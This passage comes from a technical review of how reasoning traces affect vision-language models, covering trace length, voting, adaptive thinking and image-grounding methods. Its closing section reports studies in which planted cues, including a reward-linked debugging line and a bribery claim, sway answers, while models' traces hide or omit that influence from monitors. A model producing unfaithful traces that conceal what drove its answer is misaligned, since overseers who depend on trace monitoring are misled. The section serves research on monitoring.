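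They also steered the model's internal vectors, the method behind the grey-wall example. With d for the average difference between long and short traces, and h for the model's current vector, the change at each layer is:

h′ = h + α·d

They varied α from −0.15 to 0.15, and negative values shortened the trace. The long and short traces came from the model's own answers to the test questions. Harder questions tend to get longer traces, so d may carry information about difficulty as well as length. Steering in either direction also disturbs the model. If the disturbance lowers accuracy, accuracy will peak near α = 0, and a plot of accuracy against length will rise and then fall even if length has no effect.

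### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Liu and colleagues found this rise and fall in most of their tests, which covered five reasoning-trained models and six benchmarks. The best length depended on the task. Longer traces worked better on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, while accuracy on a hallucination benchmark peaked at short or moderate lengths. Their plots show results for steering, over ranges of up to 600 tokens for reasoning tasks and 300 for hallucination. They report the same pattern for the other two methods, so the disturbance from steering is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

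These models lose accuracy when the reasoning trace is left empty, but this is weak evidence about direct answering in general, because they were trained to answer after a trace and an empty one is unlike their training data.

Because perception and reasoning peak at different lengths, a score at any single length can mislead. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a measure called RH-AUC, which they compute on RH-Bench, their own set of perception and reasoning questions. They run a model at several lengths and record its reasoning score R and its perception score H at each. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the pairs by R, and compute the area under the resulting curve:

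RH-AUC = Σ (R_{i+1} − R_i) · (H_{i+1} + H_i) / 2

Suppose a model has the rescaled pairs (0, 0.8), (0.6, 1) and (1, 0) at three lengths. The area is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74.

How to interpret the result depends on which scores set the minimum and maximum for rescaling. If they come from the same model, a fall in perception from 62 to 61 percent can look the same as a fall from 62 to 30. If they come from all models, the area depends on how much a model's reasoning score varies with length. A model that reasoned equally well at every length would get an area of zero, however good it was.

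The nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63. The best, Ocean-R1-7B, also produced the shortest traces of the six 7-billion-parameter models, averaging 90 tokens on perception questions and 262 on reasoning questions. Its training also differed from the others', so its short traces may not explain its score.

### Forcing an answer partway through

Tian and colleagues made R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 answer questions from four benchmarks at points from the very start of the reasoning trace to its end. Accuracy rose substantially over the first part of the trace and then levelled off. On two vision-heavy benchmarks, MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, which cancelled most of the earlier gain. Some of this drop may be noise, because the peak is the highest of several measurements and would exceed the final value fairly often even if true accuracy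 stayed flat.

The paper also examines how many of Vision-R1's errors an earlier stop would have avoided. GPT-5 attributed 55.23 percent of the model's errors to perception and 33.05 percent to logic. The model could "recover" from 32.35 percent by answering early. This is apparently a share of all errors, since the paper also says that most of the perceptual errors were recoverable, and 32.35 is 59 percent of 55.23.

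The study counted an error as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stop, a measure the paper describes as loose. This makes recovery look easier than it is. A model that guesses independently at five stops among four options will be right at least once with probability 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76 percent. On yes-or-no questions the figure is 97 percent. Answers forced from the same trace tend to resemble one another, so luck probably contributes less than these figures suggest, but the study has no control to measure how much. A suitable control would sample the same number of new, complete traces and count how often at least one was right.

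The measure also leaves out questions on which stopping early would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. If a model got half of the questions wrong, recovering 32.35 percent of its errors would raise accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Stopping every trace at the best common point would have raised it by only around 2 percentage points, even on the two benchmarks with the clearest late decline. Larger gains would require knowing when to stop each individual trace.

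*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* reports a simpler test on Instruct models, comparing traces of up to 1,024 tokens with traces cut off at 300, after which the model had to answer from the unfinished text. The table gives the change in points from the shorter limit when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | RealWorldQA (photographs) | MMStar (mixed) | WeMath (mathematics) |
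|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +0.8 | −2.1 | −11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.8 | −0.6 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.0 | −0.6 | −7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.1 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.0 | −1.3 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | +2.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |

Mathematics clearly needed the extra tokens. On the photographs, the step-by-step prompt had lowered these six models' scores by an average of 2.2 points compared with direct answering, and the shorter limit recovered only 0.4 points. Most of this loss must therefore arise in the first 300 tokens, although the paper concludes that models "lose focus" when they get more compute than they need. Many traces about photographs may also have ended before 300 tokens, so the limit would not have affected them.

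All six models did slightly worse on MMStar with less text, which doesn't match the late decline that Tian and colleagues saw there. However, the two tests cover different models, and Tian and colleagues measured position as a share of each trace, not in tokens.

### Larger budgets for counting blocks

The block-counting study instead raised the limit, testing Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B on three tasks with budgets of 0, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The table shows their average accuracy in percent.

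| Task | 0 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the different colours | 49.0 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Count all the blocks | 37.4 | 20.7 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| Find the projection that doesn't fit the object | 51.5 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 45.8 |

Scores on colour counting rose 10.2 points by 2,048 tokens (95 percent interval 3.4 to 17.3) and then levelled off. Scores on counting all the blocks fell 17.6 points between the smallest and largest budgets (interval 9.4 to 25.7), but nearly all of that drop came with the first 1,024 tokens. Quadrupling the budget after that lowered the score by less than a point.

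The first step also changed the prompts as well as the budget, because only the thinking runs used step-by-step prompts. The loss in block counting therefore seems to come from switching to this thinking setup, and there is little sign that it keeps growing with length. In one long trace about the total number of blocks, the model kept reconsidering how the two views fitted together. In a long trace about colours, it instead used the extra tokens to place the colours one by one in a grid of coordinates.

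Scores on the projection task fell at larger reasoning budgets, but mainly in one model. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 55.7 to 45.2 percent across the four budgets, while Gemma4-31B fell only from 47.3 to 46.5 percent.

### Traces that never finish

A thinking model can also score badly because it never gives an answer. In *You Only Think Once*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested small hybrid models on MathVision, a benchmark of 3,040 mathematics problems with pictures. They allowed 32,768 tokens per trace, stopped traces that had begun to repeat, and counted a trace without an answer as wrong. Accuracy in thinking mode is therefore the share of traces that reach an answer multiplied by the accuracy of those traces.

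The table gives percentages. For the two 4B models, the share of finished traces follows from dividing the other two figures.

| Model | Thinking mode | Non-thinking mode | Traces that finish | Accuracy of finished traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14.0 | 15.3 | 46.1 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 40.1 | 44.2 | 64.5 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.3 | 65.9 | 89.5 | 76.3 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.2 | 16.6 | 52.4 | 38.5 |
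| InternVL3.5-2B | 36.5 | 24.2 | 69.0 | 52.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 49.9 | 33.9 | 84.4 | 59.1 |

Finished traces score higher than the non-thinking mode in all six models, and Tan and colleagues conclude that thinking fails mainly because traces don't end, much less because of faulty deduction. But the two scores cover different sets of problems. Traces probably finish more often on easy problems, while the non-thinking score also includes the hard ones.

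We can bound this effect by assuming that all of a model's correct non-thinking answers fell on the problems where its trace finished. For Qwen3.5-2B, whose traces finished on 64.5 percent of problems, non-thinking accuracy on those problems would then be 44.2/64.5, or 69 percent, which is higher than the 62.2 percent accuracy of the finished traces. So for this model, and for the 0.8B version, finished traces may be no better than non-thinking answers to the same problems. For InternVL3.5-2B, the same calculation gives at most 35 percent, well below the finished traces' 52.9 percent, so its finished traces are better. The same is true of the other two InternVL models and, by a smaller margin, of Qwen3.5-4B.

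Even in non-thinking mode, the models write out a short solution before answering, so the comparison is between longer and shorter reasoning rather than between reasoning and direct answering. The Qwen models averaged between 5,800 and 14,700 tokens on MathVision in this mode, partly because these replies can also get stuck in loops.

Hard-to-read pictures seem to cause some of the stalling. MathVerse varies how much of each problem's information is in the text and how much is in the diagram. Qwen3.5-2B left 7.2 percent of traces unfinished when the text held most of the information, and 13.6 percent when the picture held all of it. In the stalled traces, models kept rechecking crowded labels, right-angle marks and grid ticks without reading them any better. Perception and non-termination therefore overlap somewhat as explanations. At 4 billion parameters, hardly any traces stalled in either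 version.

Most of these unfinished traces don't produce a correct answer, even with a longer token limit or a forced answer. With up to 80,000 tokens, most of them ended, but fewer than a quarter of them ended correctly. Forcing answers from the unfinished traces of Qwen3.5-0.8B raised accuracy from 14.0 to 22.8 percent, so about 16 percent of the forced answers were correct.

Even so, the token limit can determine which mode scores higher. Qwen3.5-2B left 35.5 percent of its traces unfinished. If nearly a quarter of those were correct with a longer limit, its thinking score would rise by almost 9 points and exceed its non-thinking score. Any study that caps length far below 32,768 tokens and reports a loss from thinking should therefore report how many traces finished, and score the unfinished ones both as errors and with a forced answer. It should also compare the two modes on the problems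 where the trace finished, since only those show the effect of complete reasoning.

Unfinished traces can't explain every loss in earlier sections. Zhang's models wrote at most a few hundred tokens on spatial questions and usually reached a conclusion, but that conclusion was often wrong because they had misdescribed the picture. Unfinished traces explain the losses of small models on hard mathematics much better than the losses on short questions about photographs.

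### One long trace, several short ones, or a prompt made for images

A model can also use extra computation to attempt the same question several times. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* compares such methods on 13 Instruct models, without further training. In voting, the model writes several traces independently and the most frequent answer is chosen. In aggregation, it reads all its traces and writes a final one. In refinement, it revises a single trace over several rounds.

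Two further methods come from work on images. One has the model describe the picture in full before it answers, and the other asks for a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in the picture and their relations. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-4B and the average time per question across benchmarks.

| Method | RealWorldQA | WeMath | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 71.8 | 58.2 | 0.1 |
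| One step-by-step trace | 69.8 | 71.6 | 5.9 |
| Voting | 72.5 | 74.3 | 44.8 |
| Aggregation | 71.0 | 75.4 | 31.4 |
| Refinement | 67.6 | 68.3 | 11.2 |
| Description first | 70.6 | 57.0 | 9.0 |
| Scene graph first | 68.8 | 57.6 | 4.7 |

Voting across traces beat a single trace on both benchmarks for all seven Qwen models. On RealWorldQA, a single trace lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 points compared with direct answering, and voting reduced that loss to 0.3 points. This suggests many perceptual errors vary from one trace to the next, because voting can't remove an error that the model makes nearly every time. The comparison doesn't include voting over direct answers, which would be the fairer baseline.

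The image prompts did worse than their purpose would suggest. Asking for a scene graph lowered accuracy on RealWorldQA in all seven models, and on WeMath it never matched a plain request to think step by step. A scene graph puts the model's reading of the picture into words before it answers, so any misreading is already in the text. (Region-guided prompts, which direct attention to part of the image, are a different method.)

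Refinement was the riskiest choice. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on RealWorldQA from 69.7 to 49.7 percent, and limiting the output to 300 tokens recovered about half of the loss.

The paper recommends small models with extra computation as an efficient substitute for large ones, but in its WeMath results the small model needs less memory without being faster. Qwen3-VL-4B with voting scores 74.3 percent in 44.8 seconds, which beats the 66.0 percent that Qwen3-VL-32B scores when it answers directly. With one reasoning trace, the 32B model scores 79.4 percent in 12.2 seconds.

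Voting over several short answers replaces a long trace better when the model often finds the solution in a short answer. Tan and colleagues tested voting over eight non-thinking answers on MathVision. Voting raised Qwen3.5-2B from 44.2 to 54.5 percent, far above its thinking score of 40.1, but used three times as many tokens as thinking. It raised InternVL3.5-4B only from 33.9 to 37.6 percent, while one long trace reached 49.9.

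### Choosing a mode for each question

A system could decide case by case whether to produce a reasoning trace, since only some questions need one. One existing rule, DART, samples two short answers and starts a long trace only if they disagree. It works well when long traces are reliable. In tests by Tan and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B scored 71.9 percent on MathVision with DART, compared with 68.3 percent when it always used thinking mode. The 0.8B model scored only 20.5 percent with DART, because disagreement sends the hardest problems to thinking mode, where the model often never finishes.

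Their own method, YOTO, guards against this. It samples up to four short answers, and a small classifier uses the model's internal vectors to estimate the probability that each is correct. The method adds up these probabilities for identical answers and stops once a total reaches 2. If no total does, the model starts one long reasoning trace. A second classifier checks the trace every 1,024 tokens. If the estimated chance of success falls below 11.8 percent, the model abandons the trace and goes back to short answers. A finished trace counts as one vote, so the short answers can outvote it.

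YOTO scored 30.7, 57.3 and 73.7 percent with the three Qwen3.5 models, more than either mode alone, but it used about twice as many tokens as thinking mode. When limited to the number of tokens that thinking mode used, it still scored 29.3, 53.0 and 71.2 percent. Removing the long trace lowered the Qwen models' scores by less than 2 points. It lowered InternVL3.5-4B's score by 11.4 points, but with that model the full method scored about the same as always thinking, at 50.1 compared with 49.9 percent.

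About one in ten of the abandoned traces would have reached the correct answer. The classifiers were trained on MathVision problems with known answers, and the same Qwen classifiers also raised average accuracy on five other benchmarks.

A model can also learn to choose when to reason. Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, divide a response into a description of what is relevant in the picture, reasoning about it, and an answer. In a sample of 1,000 questions, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could answer 36.7 percent correctly without the reasoning stage, and 32.1 percent with neither reasoning nor description. Some of these answers will have been lucky guesses, so the share of questions that need no reasoning is probably lower.

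They then trained Instruct models to choose between a full response, a description followed by an answer, and an answer alone. They first fine-tuned the models on examples of all three, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 + f for a correct response and −f for a wrong one. The value of f is 0 for a full response, 0.3 for a description and answer, and 0.5 for an answer alone.

This reward determines how much accuracy the model should give up to be brief. A direct answer with accuracy p earns an average of 1.5p − 0.5(1 − p), or 2p − 0.5, and a full response with accuracy q earns q. Answering directly therefore earns more when p is greater than (q + 0.5)/2. If reasoning gives 90 percent accuracy, the model should skip it when direct answers are more than 70 percent accurate. If reasoning gives only 30 percent, direct answers must be more than 40 percent accurate. A penalty for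 responses longer than 300 tokens and a bonus for rarely used formats that fades during training also shift this balance. Without the bonus, the model soon answered everything directly.

The table compares the trained 4B model with the two standard variants, giving accuracy in percent and average tokens in brackets.

| Benchmark | Instruct | Thinking | Trained to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 37.9 (878) | 45.8 (1,724) | 43.1 (489) |
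| MathVision | 33.3 (836) | 40.3 (1,824) | 39.2 (511) |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 84.8 (45) | 81.3 (477) | 85.6 (59) |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 76.3 (52) | 77.5 (501) | 80.3 (64) |

The trained model kept most of the improvement from thinking on mathematics and avoided the drop in performance that thinking caused on OCRBench. Some of its advantage may come from training on 44,000 questions, which included reading text in images, rather than from choosing well when to think.

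The Thinking scores on mathematics may also be too low. In tests by Tan and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model of similar size, averaged 15,900 tokens on MathVision and scored 68.3 percent. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking averaged 1,824 tokens here and scored 40.3 percent. The models differ, but such a large gap in trace length suggests that a low output limit cut off many of the traces. If so, the trained model scored close to a Thinking model that was often stopped before it finished reasoning.

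The model was also less selective about when to think than its token counts suggest. It gave full responses to 78.3 percent of reasoning questions, but also to about half of the perception questions. Since its responses on OCRBench averaged 59 tokens, those full responses can't have been much longer than 120 tokens on average, compared with 477 for the Thinking variant. Much of the saving therefore came from shorter traces, and only part from skipping them.

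## Training and tools that bring the model back to the image

Shorter reasoning traces give a model fewer chances to build on its own mistakes, but they don't make it use the image better. Several groups have tried to improve its use of the image directly, by changing the training reward or by giving the model tools to re-examine the image. They mostly judge their methods by benchmark scores, which can rise without the answers depending more on the image.

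### How training could weaken grounding

Rewards that check only the final answer let a model succeed without reading the picture. Tian and colleagues attribute visual forgetting partly to training data that is heavy on mathematics and text, and partly to next-token prediction, which encourages a model to stay consistent with what it has already written.

Liu and colleagues also found that performance on their hallucination benchmarks depended on how the models were trained. The backbones did best, followed by models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Models fine-tuned on worked examples before reinforcement learning did worst.

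The scores that Tian and colleagues list for 7-billion-parameter models don't follow this order. On HallusionBench, the backbone scored 50.0 percent and VLAA-Thinker, trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored 54.7. R1-OneVision and Vision-R1, which had both kinds of training, scored 52.5 and 49.5. On MMStar, VLAA-Thinker scored lowest of the four and Vision-R1 highest. Some of these scores come from other papers, and the models also differ in their training data, so neither set of results isolates the effect of the training recipe.

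For a cleaner comparison, Tian and colleagues trained one backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with rewards for accuracy and format only. They used 39,000 questions about science, charts, spatial relations and other subjects. The model's score rose from 54.9 to 58.9 percent on MMStar and from 50.0 to 53.2 percent on HallusionBench. Such rewards evidently don't have to lower scores on visual benchmarks, at least when the training questions are varied.

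Reinforcement learning for reasoning cannot be the only source of the problem. When Tian and colleagues inserted claims about the image into a trace, the backbone's judgements got worse toward the end of the trace even before this training.

### Rewarding correct judgements about the image

Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), the method that Tian and colleagues propose, turns that test into a training reward. It has four steps:

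1. GPT-5 writes 20 true and false claims about each training image, such as "The sky is filled with gray and thick clouds".
2. The model in training writes five responses to the question.
3. The software tests the model on a claim at each of 20 random points in each response.
4. The response earns a perception reward for correct judgements, but only if its final answer is also correct.

Let s_k be 1 if the model judges claim k correctly and 0 otherwise. Let a_k be the position of the claim in a trace of length T. The perception reward is a weighted average:

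R_perc = Σ w_k·s_k / Σ w_k, where w_k = exp(β·a_k / T)

With β = 1.5, a check at the end of the trace counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The total reward is

R = R_acc + R_fmt + γ·1[R_acc = 1]·R_perc

where R_acc rewards accuracy, R_fmt rewards format, γ is 0.1, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This condition is meant to stop the model from collecting perception rewards with trivially short traces.

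The perception reward affects training even with a weight of 0.1, because training compares each response only with the others to the same question, subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. When all five answers are correct, they differ only in their perception rewards, and the division magnifies those differences to the usual scale. VAPO therefore has its strongest effect on questions that the model already answers reliably, where a reward for accuracy alone would provide no training signal.

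The resulting 7-billion-parameter model beat Vision-R1, the best earlier model in the comparison, by 2.0 points on six mathematics and logic benchmarks and by 3.2 on four general ones. Tian and colleagues conclude that VAPO is particularly effective on vision-intensive tasks. But Vision-R1 had different training data. VAPO's gain over the same backbone trained on the same questions without the perception reward was larger on the mathematics and logic benchmarks (5.0 points) than on the general ones (3.5).

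The ablations, which used 5,000 training questions, are good evidence that the content of the claims matters. The table shows average percent accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and format rewards only | 49.0 |
| Same rewards, with claims added as ordinary training questions | 49.3 |
| VAPO with claims that don't depend on visual details | 49.8 |
| VAPO with claims related to the question | 50.6 |
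| VAPO with claims written by the model itself | 51.9 |
| VAPO | 52.5 |

The non-visual claims also create differences between correct responses, yet they added only 0.8 points. The model's own claims worked nearly as well as GPT-5's, so the method doesn't depend on knowledge from a stronger model.

It is less clear that VAPO works by reversing visual forgetting, because forgetting should do more damage in longer traces, and VAPO should then help more there. Raising the number of claims per response from 1 to 20 improved accuracy by 4.8 points on questions with traces under 300 tokens and by 4.5 points on those with longer traces. Accuracy was 51.8 percent when all the claims were in the first 60 percent of the trace and 52.4 percent when they were in the last 60 percent, a difference that could be chance variation between training runs. VAPO may instead make the model better at reading images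 at any point in the trace.

Tian and colleagues report that the trained model judged about 90 percent of claims correctly throughout the trace, and that its attention to the image declined less steeply. But judging claims is the skill that VAPO rewards, and a trace that describes the picture thoroughly would also make many claims easy to judge from the text. The experiments don't include an image swap, which could show whether the final answers follow the picture more closely than before.

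### Rewarding keywords and attention

According to *Remember-R1*, VAPO trains the model on a side task instead of supervising its reasoning. *Remember-R1* scores the reasoning trace itself with three rewards, which it adds to the reward for a correct answer. These rewards use keywords and bounding boxes that Qwen-VL-Max, a larger model, produced for about 39,000 training images and people then checked.

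The keyword reward pays for mentioning what the picture contains, such as "blue" or "leftmost bar", and pays more for late mentions. With K for the set of keywords, τ(k) for the position of the last mention of keyword k, T for the trace length (with a minimum value for short traces) and c for a scaling constant, it is

r_voc = min(1, (c / |K|)·Σ τ(k) / T)

where the sum covers the keywords that the trace mentions. The persistence reward is

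r_mem = 1 + (μ_end − μ_start)

where μ_start and μ_end are the average visual attention in the first and last parts of the trace. The region reward is the share of visual attention that falls inside the boxes relevant to the question, with more weight on later steps.

All three can reward behaviour that has little to do with grounding. A trace that lists the picture's contents near its end earns the keyword reward, even if the answer doesn't use the list. The persistence reward rises when the model attends more to the image at the end, but also when it attends less at the start. Unlike VAPO's perception reward, these rewards also go to responses with wrong answers.

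The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6 percent accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 54.8 percent for the same backbone trained only to answer correctly. The largest gain was 5.3 points, on MathVista. The gain on the photographs of RealWorldQA was 1.1 points.

Removing the region reward lowered the average by 2.0 points, removing the keyword reward by 1.7, and removing the persistence reward by 1.1. Sustaining total attention seems to matter less than where it goes, which fits the negligible gain that Tian and colleagues got from rewarding visual attention alone. But the annotations may also have passed on some of the larger model's knowledge, since it had the correct answer when it drew the boxes. *Remember-R1* does not include a version in which the model being trained produces its own annotations.

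Visual attention also declined more slowly in the trained model on both LogicVista and MMStar. One of the rewards directly encouraged this, so the result shows that the training worked as designed, but it doesn't show that the answers depend more on the image.

### Traces that cite coordinates

A trace can also record where in the picture each observation comes from. *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of such traces. One question is about the colour of the plate held by the woman beside the man. The trace gives a bounding box for the man, then the woman, then the plate, followed by the answer, "White". A person or a program can check each box against the picture, which is harder to do with ordinary prose.

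They trained two versions of LLaVA, an older open model, on 23,028 of these examples and tested them on 994 others. For the 7-billion-parameter version, answer accuracy rose from 70.0 to 74.5 percent, and the share of correct boxes from 9.8 to 63.3 percent. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same questions without coordinates, so the gain in answer accuracy may come from practice on this kind of question.

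To test whether answers rest on what the model located, Wu and colleagues define a consistency score:

consistency = N_both / (N_both + N_one)

N_both is the number of questions where both the answer and the box are correct, and N_one is the number where only one is. The score rose from 10.1 to 58.1 percent, which the researchers interpret as a large reduction in hallucination.

Most of that rise follows from the better boxes. If a share A of answers and a share G of boxes are correct, independently of each other, the expected consistency is A·G / (A + G − A·G). The table compares this baseline with the consistency of the trained 7-billion-parameter model, in percent.

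| Question type | Correct answers | Correct boxes | Consistency | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute of an object | 72.8 | 66.7 | 56.1 | 53.4 |
| True or false | 88.3 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 57.0 |
| Which object | 62.3 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 44.9 |

The link between locating something and answering correctly was clear only for questions about which object is in a given place. On true-or-false questions, the model was no more likely to be right when its box was right. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

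Coordinates also don't prove that the model saw anything. ViGoRL, for example, located a cave in a plain grey image. Zhang tested a related format by having seven models fill in a structured record before answering questions about overlapping shapes. The record listed both objects, their boxes, which one was partly hidden and which was in front. In scenes where size reveals the answer, filling in the record helped five models recover 13 to 20 points of the loss from free reasoning. But in the twin scenes, where size doesn't help, the field for the front object was correct only 50 to 73 percent of the time. The models could fill in the record and still rely mostly on the rule that the lower object is closer.

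### Showing the image again, whole or in part

Take-along visual conditioning, the method in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting*, puts image tokens back into the context during reasoning. This addresses forgetting directly, but processing the image repeatedly takes time and memory, and *Remember-R1* warns that it may break up the reasoning. Better training may also provide some of the same benefit. When Tian and colleagues added visual replay, their own training-free version, to the model they had trained with VAPO, the average score across six benchmarks fell from 56.0 to 55.8 percent. Either VAPO had already corrected the problem that replay addresses, or the gain from replay was too small to detect.

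Showing the model part of the image at a higher resolution can do more, because it supplies details that the original image tokens left out. In "thinking with images", the model writes a command to crop or zoom into a region, receives the result as a new image, and continues reasoning. DeepEyes, a model trained to do this, scored 91.3 percent on questions about a single small detail in HR-Bench-4K, a benchmark of very large images, compared with 66.8 percent for GPT-4o. On questions that relate several objects, DeepEyes scored 59.0 percent and GPT-4o scored 63.3 percent. The two models differ in much more than their tools, but cropping does remove the surroundings needed to answer such questions.

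The model also has to choose the region before it can see the detail clearly. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling over Perception*, call this circular problem the grounding paradox. If the first crop misses the important detail, nothing tells the model so, and it tends to explain away what it found instead of starting over. Their solution is to sample many traces that look in different places. If each trace finds the right region with probability p, then at least one of K independent traces finds it with probability

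1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.3 and K = 8, the chance that at least one trace finds the right region is 94 percent. But p varies between questions, and more samples don't help on questions where the model never finds the region. If p were 0.6 on half of the questions and zero on the rest, the average would still be 0.3, but no number of traces would find the region on more than half of the questions.

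Finding the region in one trace is also useless if the other traces outvote it. The method therefore runs four rounds of eight traces each:

- After each round, it drops the 40 percent of traces with the highest uncertainty at their most uncertain tokens.
- The model summarises the rest in an "evidence ledger" of confirmed observations and open conflicts. Each conflict comes with a region to inspect.
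- In the next round, about half of the traces receive the ledger and half start without it.
- At the end, all the retained traces vote, and the more certain ones count for more.

The ledger could easily make things worse, because it marks confirmed observations as needing no further checking, and models tend to follow written statements even when the image contradicts them. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by using the traces generated without access to the ledger, and by moving an observation back to the open conflicts when new evidence contradicts it.

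The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Ordinary voting uses the same number of traces as the full method.

| Benchmark | Model alone | Ordinary voting | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench | 91.1 | 92.1 | 94.8 |
| HR-Bench-4K | 81.0 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| HR-Bench-8K | 80.6 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| TreeBench | 46.4 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 50.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |

The full method gained an average of 5.7 points over the model alone, of which ordinary voting accounted for 3.2. Its lead over the best competing method is smaller still. On V* Bench, it answered two more of the 191 questions correctly.

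Some of the remaining gain probably has little to do with finding small details. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the method beat voting by an average of 2.2 points on these five benchmarks, but by 4.0 on five general ones, including MathVista and LogicVista. Jiang and colleagues say perception is usually not the bottleneck on the general benchmarks. The ledger may help there by directing later traces to whatever the earlier ones disagreed about, such as a step in a calculation.

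The evaluation on TreeBench measured where the model looked, which most of the training studies did not do independently of their own rewards. TreeBench marks the image region needed to answer each question. In the first round, the model's crops overlapped with this region less than those of the strongest competing method, as expected because the exploration was deliberately varied. The overlap grew with every round and ended up higher than the competing method's. This is evidence that the model found better visual information, but it doesn't show that the answers in those traces depended on that information.

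### Training the answer to follow the image

None of these methods directly addresses the failure Zhang found, in which a model that has written a false statement then ignores an image that contradicts it. Zhang first looked for a remedy that needs no training. One attempt monitored the model's direct answer while it reasoned. Whenever a new sentence turned the model away from that answer, the software resampled the sentence up to four times and deleted it if every version had the same effect.

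This recovered 10 to 22 points in the six cases where reasoning had done significant harm, but it never significantly beat direct answering, and it used 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning. It treats any departure from the direct answer as an error, so it also discarded most of the corrections that reasoning would have made and in effect gives the direct answer with an explanation.

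Zhang then ran a fine-tuning pilot on a single open model, with the hypotheses and decision rules written down in advance. The pilot used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each training example paired an image with a fixed reasoning trace. The image alone determined the correct answer, so copying the trace's conclusion was no longer reliable.

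After this training, the model's answers again followed the image on natural photographs, even with a fixed reasoning trace in context. Of the remedies here, this is the only one judged by whether the answers depended on the image. It shows that an open model can learn to use the image when it answers, but the evidence comes from one model and a narrow set of spatial questions, so it is unclear how widely this holds.

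As with the earlier swap tests, a model's ability to follow a new image doesn't show that it would correct its own misreading of an unchanged one. Training a model to trust its immediate impression over its own text could also do harm when the reasoning trace is more reliable, because the model might discard a correct calculation. The training data would therefore also need examples in which the answer has to come from the reasoning.

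## Whether the trace shows what the answer was based on

People who can't retrain a model might still catch ungrounded answers by reading its reasoning traces, but only if the traces are faithful, meaning that they show what influenced the answer. Earlier sections gave some reasons to doubt that they are. Models sometimes contradict their own trace after a misleading caption, or write that they are rechecking an image when the check changes nothing. Researchers can measure faithfulness by planting a misleading cue and testing whether someone reading the trace would notice its influence.

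### Planted cues and two kinds of monitor

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, used MathVerse problems in which the picture contains the whole problem, including the question, and added a text cue naming a wrong option. The cue had four versions: a Stanford professor's answer, the user's own guess, a line of debugging output that linked an option to the reward, and a claim that the model had bribed someone for the exam solution.

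They tested Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL-Thinking (8 and 32 billion). For each model, they kept the problems it usually solved without a cue, and sampled ten answers with the cue and ten without. All the cues except the debugging line consistently moved answers toward the wrong option, and the professor had more influence than the user.

Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then read the traces as a monitor. In the cue check, it knew about the cue and judged whether the cue had influenced the answer. In the image check, it knew of no cue and judged whether the reasoning had relied on the image. The score is essentially

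sensitivity × specificity

with an adjustment for answers that would have matched the cue anyway. A perfect monitor scores 1, random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags every trace scores 0. The paper gives the scores only in charts, so the direction of the results is clearer than the exact rates.

For the Instruct models, the image check worked better than the cue check. Their traces seldom mentioned the cue, but they were short enough for contradictions to stand out. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55 degrees, which was not among the options, and then chose 90 degrees, as the cue had suggested. The image check flagged that the answer didn't follow from the calculation, but the cue check found no influence.

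For the Thinking models, the cue check worked better. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking derived a length of 2√3 from a diagram, wrote that it should follow the professor instead, and answered 6. The cue check detected this reliance on the professor, but the image check rated the response as grounded in the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that long, fluent traces can hide a model's reliance on text.

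In this example, though, the trace included the model's reason for changing its answer, and the monitor had been instructed to reject answers that contradict what the model had read from the image. A better monitor might avoid this mistake. InternVL3-38B did worse on the image check and GPT-5.4-mini did about as well, so the difficulty isn't specific to one monitor, but the study did not include a large frontier model.

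The contrast between Instruct and Thinking models may also come from something other than reasoning training, because the two pairs belong to different generations of Qwen. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* supports the claim about mentioning cues with evidence from a wider range of models. Ordinary models and models fine-tuned only on worked examples almost never acknowledged cues. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning did so much more often.

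Even the models trained with reinforcement learning rarely mentioned subtle visual cues, such as a thicker box around one of two objects. No model acknowledged using gender as a clue when judging whether a person in a photograph had blond hair, although many mentioned the person's gender in the trace.

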